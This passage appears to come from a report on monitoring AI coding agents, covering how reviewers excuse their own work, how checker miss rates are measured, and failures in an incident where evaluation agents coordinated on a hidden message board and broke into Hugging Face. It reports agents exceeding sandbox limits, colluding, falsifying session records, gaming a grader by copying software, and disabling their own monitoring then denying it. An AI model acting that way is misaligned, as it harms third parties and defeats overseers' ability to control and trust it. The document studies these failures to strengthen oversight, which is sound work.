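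There is clearer evidence that models excuse their own actions, and there is an easy remedy. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both in a new conversation and in the conversation where the model had just taken them. The second case arises when a developer asks an agent whether its last change is safe.

Models were more lenient when they reviewed their own code or actions in the same conversation than in a new one. In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a patch that passed its tests above a patch that failed them 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when it rated its own patch in the same reply. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation,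 but 0 after it had leaked them itself. A larger reasoning budget made no consistent difference.

The bias depended on whether the model saw the action among its own earlier replies. In a new conversation, telling the model "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this" typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. A developer can therefore avoid most of the problem by passing the work to a new session, although this costs more because the model has to read everything again.

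The bias is also easy to miss in testing. It was often weak or absent when a model rated another model's work, even when the conversation made that work look like its own. A company that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples could get a reassuring score and then deploy the monitor in the setting where it performs worst.

### Which model should monitor

OpenAI monitors its agents with one of its own strongest models, which drew the objection that the monitor may share the agent's blind spots or excuse behaviour it would engage in itself. If a model ever pursued aims of its own, a second copy might choose not to report them.

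Williams agrees that this is a real concern and that OpenAI should measure it, but he still thinks the most powerful models make the best main monitors for now. One reason is that the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly models trying too hard to finish the task. A monitor with the same flaw would presumably try hard to find problems, since that is its task. He adds that older models also read each session.

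The two sides are partly answering different questions, namely which model is the best sole monitor and which is the best one to add as a second. Suppose the strongest model misses 10% of problems, and a weaker model from another family misses 40%. The weaker model misses four times as many problems on its own, but it could still be the better second monitor. If its misses were independent of the strongest model's, the pair would miss 4% of problems, while two strong monitors that share half their misses would miss about 5%.

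Evidence from code review suggests that the misses of a model from another company wouldn't be independent of the main monitor's, but also that a second run of the same model can add very little. In Song's experiment, another session of the same model found 8 of the 94 errors that the first had missed, and GPT-5.4 found 29. These results support using the strongest model as the main monitor and a different, still capable model as the second. An older model from the same company is a less certain choice, because it is probably weaker and may have learned from much of the same data. It would help to know how many real problems older models catch that the strongest one misses.

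These calculations don't account for deliberate collusion, in which the checks would all miss the same worst cases. OpenAI had found no sign of it. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model's leniency when reviewing its own work can look much the same as collusion from outside, so such leniency isn't necessarily deliberate.

### Ways to make a second check different

Changing only the prompt seems to give the least independence. When Khullar and colleagues reworded their instructions in new conversations, the ratings barely changed. Changing the effort setting isn't much better. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong changes that it accepted at low effort, but adding the low-effort review to the high-effort one would have caught only one more. Changing the prompt can help more when each reviewer is told to look for different problems, as Cloudflare's specialised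 reviewers are. That helps if a model overlooked a missing permission check because it was focused on the database query, but not if it can't tell that the check is missing.

A reviewer from a different model family probably catches somewhat more, but it also raises some new false alarms. Song counted 1,995 false alarms from outside reviewers, and 136 of them wrongly claimed that a feature or tool from the original model's developer didn't exist.

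Giving a checker different information can remove a blind spot it shares with other checkers. At the online shop, a single monitor that reads the settings file could notice a problem that any number of gates would miss without that file. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits of the user's request, Claude Code's miss rate fell by more than it did with any second checker in the table. More information doesn't always help, though. When Song gave GPT-5.4 the original request as well as the finished work, the model's combined score for recall and precision hardly changed.

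Giving two checkers different information may also protect against different failures. Anthropic's gate leaves out tool results and OpenAI's reads them, so each runs a risk that the other avoids. If the two designs were used together and either could block an action, they should both miss fewer of the same problems than two copies of one design would, though they would also produce more false alarms.

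The best evidence is for adding a different kind of check. In Shen and colleagues' study, all 55 wrong changes had passed a test suite. Opus, at medium effort, then caught 53% of them and rejected only two of the 35 correct changes. Haiku, reading the same changes with the same tools, caught 19% of the wrong changes Opus had missed. Those changes had already passed two checks, so they were bound to be harder to catch. Still, adding Opus after the tests caught far more wrong changes than adding Haiku after Opus.

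Different kinds of checks help less if they depend on the same misunderstanding, as when the agent at the online shop tested its own faulty query. *The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends a separately written specification, so that every check can compare the code with something other than itself. But if every check relies on the same specification, its flaws can become a shared blind spot, as unclear passages did for the agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

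## Measuring how much the checkers miss

When a checker raises a false alarm, someone opens the alert and finds nothing wrong, which leaves a record. A miss produces no alert, so it looks exactly like a correct pass. The session sits in storage with millions of harmless ones, and nobody learns of the problem unless they later notice the damage.

To measure how often a checker misses problems, a team needs cases where it knows, independently of the checker, whether there is a problem. Every way of getting such cases introduces a bias, and the least biased methods take the most work because serious problems are so rare.

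### Real incidents

The most realistic cases are ones where an agent really did go too far, such as the 52 actions Anthropic used to measure a 17% miss rate for auto mode's classifier.

A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss one harmful action in eleven or nearly one in three. Estimating a rate like this to within five percentage points either way would take about 220 cases, and getting within two points would take about 1,360.

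Adding more cases would not remove the selection bias. The set contains only actions that someone refused or flagged, so the 52 cases leave out any action that looked harmless to everybody. The study with paid testers suggests that such actions tend to look harmless to the classifier too, so the true miss rate is probably higher than the measured one. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's fast filter on this set, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate is an underestimate, and the 17% may be one too. A smaller bias could make the measured rate too high. Employees sometimes refuse an action only because they want the task done differently, and if the set includes any of those refusals, the classifier was right to allow the actions but they were counted as misses.

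### Planted faults

A team that plants faults can have as many as it likes and knows where each one is, but planting them well is laborious. For the SilentSwap benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes that each caused code to contradict its documentation. They wrote a new test for each change. The new test had to pass on the original code and fail on the altered code, and the project's existing tests had to pass on both. They then repeated the check with the project's other planted changes in place. Without these steps, some "faults" might have had no effect, and a monitor that correctly ignored them would have been marked wrong.

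A test with planted faults also needs harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones, since a checker can catch every fault by flagging everything. *Shall We Approve?* pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but runs harmless code. The researchers' own approver, given only the session's text, reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 71.6% to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Another model blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and the same share of the safe ones, so its verdicts did not help tell the two apart.

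Planted faults can be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Auto mode's classifier missed a smaller share of the data leaks Anthropic synthesized than of the real overeager actions, but it missed a far larger share of the out-of-scope actions in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

Recall also depends on whether it is counted by action or by session. In one test of OpenAI's Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, and recall was 96.1%. A long session also gives the reviewer many chances to reject something harmless, so recall for whole sessions should be reported with the false alarm rate for whole sessions.

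### A test set the developer never sees

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company inserted synthetic failures of varying severity into real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. Anthropic says the pilot lasted two weeks. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks and recommendations with Anthropic, which changed the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to.

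On the hidden set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The hidden set matters because a developer who has seen the test cases can write fixes that work only on those cases. If every shared attack happened to involve the same cloud provider, a rule about that provider would bring the miss rate on the shared attacks to zero without catching the same behaviour elsewhere. Such a narrow fix would have barely lowered the miss rate on the hidden set.

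The published figures suggest that most of the improvement carried over to the hidden attacks. If the old version also missed 12% of these, it missed 120 of every 1,000 and caught 880. The new version would miss 60 of those 120 and about 18 of the 880, for a total of 78 misses, or 7.8%, which is close to the 7% for both sets together. However, Anthropic published no false alarm rates for the two versions, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

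Once a developer uses a hidden set's results to choose the next change, the set has become part of the development process, and the next round needs new cases. Apollo Research plans to run such campaigns periodically, for instance when a new version of a monitor ships.

Auto mode's classifier now has at least five published miss rates.

| Test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the company (1,000) | 5.7% |
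| Apollo's synthetic attacks, shared and hidden sets together | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers (1,053) | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (52) | 17% |
| Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 70.3% |

Sampling error explains little of this spread, because the tests with about 1,000 cases are accurate to within two percentage points. The classifier also changed between some of the tests, but the cases differ far more. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A company that wants the miss rate for its own agents has to read some of their sessions to find out what kinds of mistakes the agents make.

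### Reading what the checker passed

If people read $n$ random sessions that the monitor did not flag and find no problems, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If readers find no missed problems in 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed problems at about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million sessions would contain 10,000 missed problems. Reading the 3,000 sessions would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If the readers spot only 70% of the problems in the sessions they read, the bound rises to about 1.4 in 1,000.

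The company in the earlier example had 100 serious problems in 10 million sessions, and its monitor caught 90. The other ten are among the nearly 10 million unflagged sessions. People would have to read roughly three million of those sessions, which would take a million hours, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten. A random audit can show that a kind of miss isn't common, but it can't establish a monitor's recall on rare, serious problems.

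Auditors can learn more in the same number of hours by reading more of the sessions where a miss is likely, such as those that scored just below the alert threshold. They must then weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose a monitor sorts 10,000 sessions into three groups and auditors read 100 from each.

| Group | Sessions | Problems found in 100 | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
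| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Borderline | 900 | 5 | 45 |
| Clear pass | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor's estimated recall is 50 out of 95, or 53%. If the readers had found a problem in just one of the clear passes, that session would have represented 90 sessions, and the estimate would have dropped to 27%.

Researchers who use this design have the same difficulty. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports an audit with a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. Even so, the researchers struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their recall estimates had wide intervals. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a smaller check of three model graders, using ten sessions per grader. The person who read the sessions did not know the grader's verdict or which agent had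 produced each session, so could not simply agree with the grader.

Modest samples are enough to measure common faults. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly audit of about 300 short texts that a model had already checked. The sample includes texts that the model passed, revised or dropped, and is weighted towards those about new products, where the model is most likely to go wrong. At least three people rate the texts, and the model passes the audit if it falls within the range of the human ratings. A sample of 300 would be nearly useless for measuring rare harms, because the true rate could still be 1% even if the sample contained none.

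Some teams instead read everything in a small batch. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 of the agent's simulated conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate caught none of the 23, so its recall on such defects could be at most about 14%.

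In a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate blocked none of them. The developers had set the gate to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the model's notes did not affect the result. Testing the model alone would have made the gate look far better than it was, so teams should measure recall at the point where something gets blocked or a person gets an alert.

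### Correcting the checker's own count

If a team has measured a checker's recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$ on a labelled sample, it can use them to correct the share of items that the checker flags. Let $a$ be that share. The estimated share of real problems is then

$$p = \frac{a - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to judges, meaning models that grade other models' work. Suppose a judge with 20% recall flags 10% of conversations. The true share of faulty conversations is 50% if the judge raises no false alarms and 33% if its false alarm rate is 5%.

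The correction fails when the checker flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula then gives zero or a negative number, however many defects there are.

The formula also becomes unreliable when problems are very rare. The monitor in the earlier example has 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, and it flags 10,090 of 10 million sessions. With these exact rates, the formula gives the correct answer of 100 problems. But if the team estimates the false alarm rate at 0.099%, the formula gives 211, and at 0.101% it gives a negative number. No realistic labelled sample could measure the rate that precisely. The formula is useful for ordinary bugs, which are common, but not for disasters that occur once in 100,000 sessions.

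### Estimating from the overlap of two checkers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, works on faults. Suppose one checker finds $n_1$ problems, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same. The second checker found a share $m/n_1$ of the first one's problems. If it also finds that share of all problems, the total is

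$$N \approx \frac{n_2}{m/n_1} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The method is attractive for monitoring because it doesn't require knowing the true number of problems in advance. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a design, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. The original study covered 13 reviews with an unknown number of faults. Later experiments put known faults back into documents so researchers could check the estimates.

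Anthropic's study with paid testers allows a similar check, because every one of its 1,053 commands was dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of them, the testers blocked 143, and both blocked 137. The formula gives

$$\frac{937 \times 143}{137} \approx 978$$

Between them, the classifier and the testers blocked 943 commands, so the formula implies that 35 got past both. The real number was 110.

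Two of the studies of paired AI reviewers also allow this check, and there the method did no better.

| Checkers | Actual problems | Estimated problems | Missed by both, estimated | Missed by both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier and paid testers | 1,053 | 978 | 35 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Shen and colleagues) | 55 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 150 | 102 | 17 | 65 |

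All three estimates are too low because the two checkers tend to catch the same problems, which makes $m$ too large. A team that knew only the verdicts of the pair of Claude models would conclude that the models had found nearly all the wrong changes, when they had missed 38% of them.

False alarms bias the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too high. They add to $n_1$ or $n_2$, but if the other checker doesn't repeat them, they add nothing to $m$. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a text search for the places where the proof uses each result with a complete index of those places. The search had a precision of 81.8%, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. They show that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate always equals the true number divided by the other list's precision. By the same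 arithmetic, unconfirmed alerts with a precision of 14% could inflate an estimate sevenfold.

A team should therefore confirm each flag before counting it, and treat the result as a minimum. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. The first marked 15 as defective and the second marked nine, and they agreed on eight. The formula gives about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the two found between them. But both read the same transcripts with the same instructions, so they probably overlooked some of the same defects. The comparison still shows that the second person missed a good deal, marking only eight of the first person's 15.

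### When the answer key is not independent

Any of these measurements can be wrong if the labels come from something that shares the checker's errors. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has this weakness because a model supplied the labels. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious at a severity of 7 or higher, where 7 meant something on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

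The classifier has already removed the harmful actions it could recognise from the auto mode sessions, and a model that grades those sessions may also miss much of the harm that remains. Suppose the grader recognises 90% of the harm in manual sessions but only 40% of the harm that got past the classifier. The true rates would then be 7% for manual sessions and 6% for auto mode, and most of auto mode's advantage would disappear. The 90% and 40% figures are invented, and nothing published shows that the grader is this uneven, but checking its overall accuracy would not show whether it is.

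*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends measuring a grader's errors separately in each group, which requires many labelled cases. In its example, 48 per group were too few for a precise correction, and only one of three differences would keep its direction if each group's rate could be off by five percentage points. The gap in Anthropic's comparison is 3.9 points, so it would disappear if the two groups' rates were each off by two points in opposite directions.

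OpenAI's 0.9% false alarm rate for Auto-review is circular in a different way, because Trębacz and colleagues counted every denial of a user-approved request as a false alarm. A reviewer that approved everything would score perfectly on this measure. If one in 200 of the user-approved requests was dangerous and Auto-review denied 90% of those, half of its apparent false alarms would be correct denials.

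Adding model judges doesn't necessarily produce an independent answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that one grading model had confidently gotten wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. A majority vote would have confirmed most of the mistakes.

Human labels are better because people's errors are less likely to match a model's, but they aren't a perfect standard. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a team that treats fallible human labels as the truth measures how often the judge agrees with people, not how often the judge is right. The team can correct for this if it knows the human error rates and people's errors are independent of the judge's. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the human reader ignored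 some edits as unimportant, although the written rules counted every edit, and the researchers concluded that the model had applied the rules correctly.

### When the checker or the agent changes

A measured miss rate applies only to the version of the checker that was tested. Anthropic measured the 17% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and replacing that model could raise or lower the rate.

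*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three openly available models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The new Gemma model was stricter on specially constructed proposals, but not clearly so on ordinary ones. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. On code review, the new Mistral model was more lenient than the old one but still distinguished good work from bad, so testing it on one task would not have shown how it behaved on the other.

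They recommend a trial of about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases before a new judge replaces an old one. The team first checks whether the scores still vary, then whether the new judge ranks the cases differently, and finally whether it is only stricter or more lenient overall. Adjusting the threshold fixes only an overall change in strictness. If the ranking has changed, the team has to score its earlier cases again. If the scores no longer vary, the team should not use the new judge for that task.

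Companies often rent a judge from a provider that can update it at any time without warning, so a drop in scores could mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled cases during normal operation. Changes to the product can't affect those cases, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 trial runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test as each new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each repeated test adds another opportunity to cross the threshold by chance, which Li's method accounts for.

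A fixed test set goes out of date as agents start to make new kinds of mistakes. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one, and recording the share of cases where the old and new versions disagree. That share can be much larger than the change in the miss rate. By the estimate above, about 8% of Apollo's hidden attacks got a different verdict after Anthropic's changes, while the miss rate fell by about four percentage points. The newly missed attacks are worth examining separately, because the overall improvement hides them.

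A new agent can change the miss rate even if the checker stays the same. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones a month, and the checker catches 95% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. The checker catches 86 of the 100. If a better agent makes 20 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, the checker catches 29 of the 40. Its recall, the share of mistakes it catches, has fallen from 86% to about 73%, although it now misses 11 mistakes a month instead of 14. A team that tracked only recall would think its protection had got worse.

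## Cases in which the chain failed

A low miss rate is of little use if the checker isn't running or nobody acts on its alerts. Let $c$ be a monitor's coverage and $r$ its recall. Let $e$ be the share of its correct alerts that reach someone with the authority to stop the work, and $d$ the share of those on which that person acts in time. The chance of stopping a given problem is then

$$c \times r \times e \times d$$

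If $c$ is 95%, $r$ is 90%, and $e$ and $d$ are each 80%, a company stops only 55% of problems, even though its monitor misses 10% of those it reads. If any one factor is zero, the company stops none.

### An evaluation without a monitor

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is an evaluation in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to write a working attack on it. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

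Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI already had a session monitor for its coding agents and an approval gate called Auto-review, but neither ran on this evaluation. The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI had reported in March was for internal coding traffic, which didn't include the evaluation. If half of a company's agent actions take place in tests and training runs, a monitor that reads 99.9% of the other half covers only about 50% of the total.

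OpenAI removes some safeguards from such evaluations to measure everything a model can do. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that refuses hacking tasks, but not to leave out a session monitor, which can read the record without interfering with the task. OpenAI attributes the omission to having focused its monitoring more on staff's use of coding agents than on research.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on an incident OpenAI had not studied. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, and METR did not check the claim because OpenAI's safeguards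 were outside the scope of its investigation.

The claim is still plausible for this incident. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and hundreds of them kept working on it for many hours, so the monitor would have had many chances to notice. But the claim is much weaker evidence about an incident with fewer agents or less candid reasoning. In preliminary tests, OpenAI also ran Auto-review on some of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

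A company can avoid this kind of gap by listing every place where its models can use tools and requiring a reason for each one it leaves unmonitored. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for every use of its Astra models with tools. Other developers may need to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

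### Warnings that led nowhere

Well before the attack, OpenAI staff noticed unusual activity in a shared service from which the agents downloaded software packages, and ordinary security tools also detected it. The agents were leaving their messages there.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and other cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn what this meant |
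| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
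| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the intrusion |

By 27 June, at least two groups inside OpenAI had come across the agents' message board. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the compromise as a security flaw and fixed the flaw. The agents had found it while trying to pass an evaluation, which OpenAI then restarted. By 8 July, agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board.

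The decision on 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so a network scan would have looked less alarming there than almost anywhere else. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge the early response. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

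A more accurate monitor would not have changed this decision, since the alert was correct and responders had traced it to its source. They needed a rule listing the kinds of agent behaviour that require a halt even when the evaluation seems to explain them. Obvious candidates would be communicating with agents on unrelated tasks and reaching a network the agent is supposed to be cut off from. Someone also needed to be responsible for finding out whether the behaviour seen in May was happening elsewhere.

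### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI has since written rules for these decisions. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they should pause the work.

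In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the work unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. The alert on 27 June was accurate, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had rated it severe. Responders could still avoid a pause by counting an accurate alert as a false alarm if they thought they could explain the behaviour. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false alarm as an alert about behaviour that didn't happen.

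OpenAI is also working out how to define severity, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, and software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually aims to have severe cases trigger a shutdown automatically.

The two 30-minute limits add up to an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. An hour would be far too slow to stop a single command that deletes a database.

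The rule will also pause some harmless work. The company in the earlier monitoring example gets 122 top-rated alerts a month, 50 of them false. If a fifth of the false alerts take staff more than 30 minutes to clear, the company will pause ten harmless runs a month. That is tolerable if each pause delays work by a few hours. But if researchers find the pauses a nuisance, they will press for a higher alert threshold, and the monitor will miss more real problems.

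### AI analysts that excused what they read

A monitor can also read the right record and misjudge it. This happened repeatedly to the people who investigated the incident for METR. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. They had about 1,300 session records, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

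The investigators could not have read all the session records themselves. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the records to 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words a novel and 250 words a minute, reading them would take one person 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often delegated parts of it to other agents. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per session. A single reading by a monitor costs far less, but the investigators had to search the same records many times for different kinds of behaviour.

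METR describes several errors by these AI analysts. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of sessions. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one session, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive.

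When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. One of its reasons was that the agent had received approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. The attacking agents had reasoned similarly. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the agent and checker may have made correlated errors.

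A written rule on who can give permission would address this error. Anthropic's approval gate has such a rule, which says that only the user can authorise something the agent chose to do. An analyst with the same rule would have had to check whether anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face had approved the change, and would have found that nobody had. METR got somewhat better results by changing its instructions, though it still expects that some errors remain undetected.

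METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the session records, in what appeared to be small and obvious tests. Its first search for deception had missed this. Investigators therefore need a second record, from a system that the agents can't reach, to compare with the first.

Investigators also need to know how much evidence is missing. OpenAI first provided roughly 285 sessions, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked in the set for the sessions in which agents had written them. OpenAI ran a larger version of this test, which suggested that the set contained only about 30% of the attack-related activity.

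OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. When METR repeated the test with 100 random messages, an AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Matching messages to actions is a sensible task to delegate because a person can check a claimed match by comparing the message with the action. A summary of why an agent did something is much harder to check.

The missing sessions made a considerable difference. Greenblatt writes that the team did not learn until the third visit about the falsified records, the agent that had coordinated much of the work and the overall structure of the agents' projects. Greenblatt thinks AI agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand them, even with AI help. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites the investigators' experience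 as a reason to doubt AI monitoring as a defence, and Albergotti draws a similar conclusion.

That conclusion is partly right, but it combines two tasks of very different difficulty. The investigators wanted to reconstruct what 1,200 agents had done, in what order and why. A monitor only has to detect that something is badly wrong in one of those sessions and alert a person. The number of agents made the reconstruction harder, but it gave a monitor more chances to detect the problem. A monitor that passed 90% of the attacking sessions would still almost certainly flag at least one of 50 if its errors were independent. But it could pass all 50 if it accepted "the board approved it" as a justification.

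METR also believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the investigators didn't have that time and couldn't have done the investigation without AI. They checked the most important claims by hand and asked the analysts to set out their evidence. This is a reasonable way to use an unreliable assistant, but it doesn't reveal important events that no analyst mentions.

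### Checks that stopped or measured the wrong thing

Checks can also fail much less dramatically. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice's software platform for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote the software, a separate agent reviewed each change in a new session, and the operator tried each change on a private copy before approving its release. The researchers interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records.

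This arrangement worked well for anything the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly. The clearest failures involved things the operator could learn about only from other software.

Several monitors were supposed to confirm that the platform had backups, but they checked only that certain steps in the backup process had happened, not that a usable backup existed. Such a monitor might confirm that the nightly job produced a file, even if the file was unreadable. The reliable check is to restore the backup on a test system and compare the result with the original data.

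OpenAI found a similar weakness in its training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software, and it earned a high reward by copying the original because the automated grader judged only the result. This mistake does more harm in a training grader than in an ordinary checker, because the reward teaches the model to repeat the behavior. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident. It is now extending the use of graders that also judge how an agent completed its task.

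On the healthcare platform, an audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 45 of a platform's 50 checks pass, the pass rate is 90%. If the five failing checks then crash before they can report, this method divides 45 by 45, and the pass rate rises to 100% although nothing has improved. Dividing by the 50 checks that should have run would keep it at 90%, and listing the five missing checks would show the operator which ones to investigate.

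A check should report each time it finishes, and a separate system should raise an alert when an expected report doesn't arrive. A team can also occasionally feed the check a known fault to confirm that it still responds. The operator, who told the researchers "I don't trust a test just because it passes," did something similar with tests, recreating particular failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

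Agents can also interfere with the checks. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal monitoring during their tasks and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that no automatic system stopped either of the two runs and OpenAI has since revised one of its review checks. One safeguard is to run the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it. An alert for missing reports would help here too, whether the monitor had crashed or an agent had turned it off.

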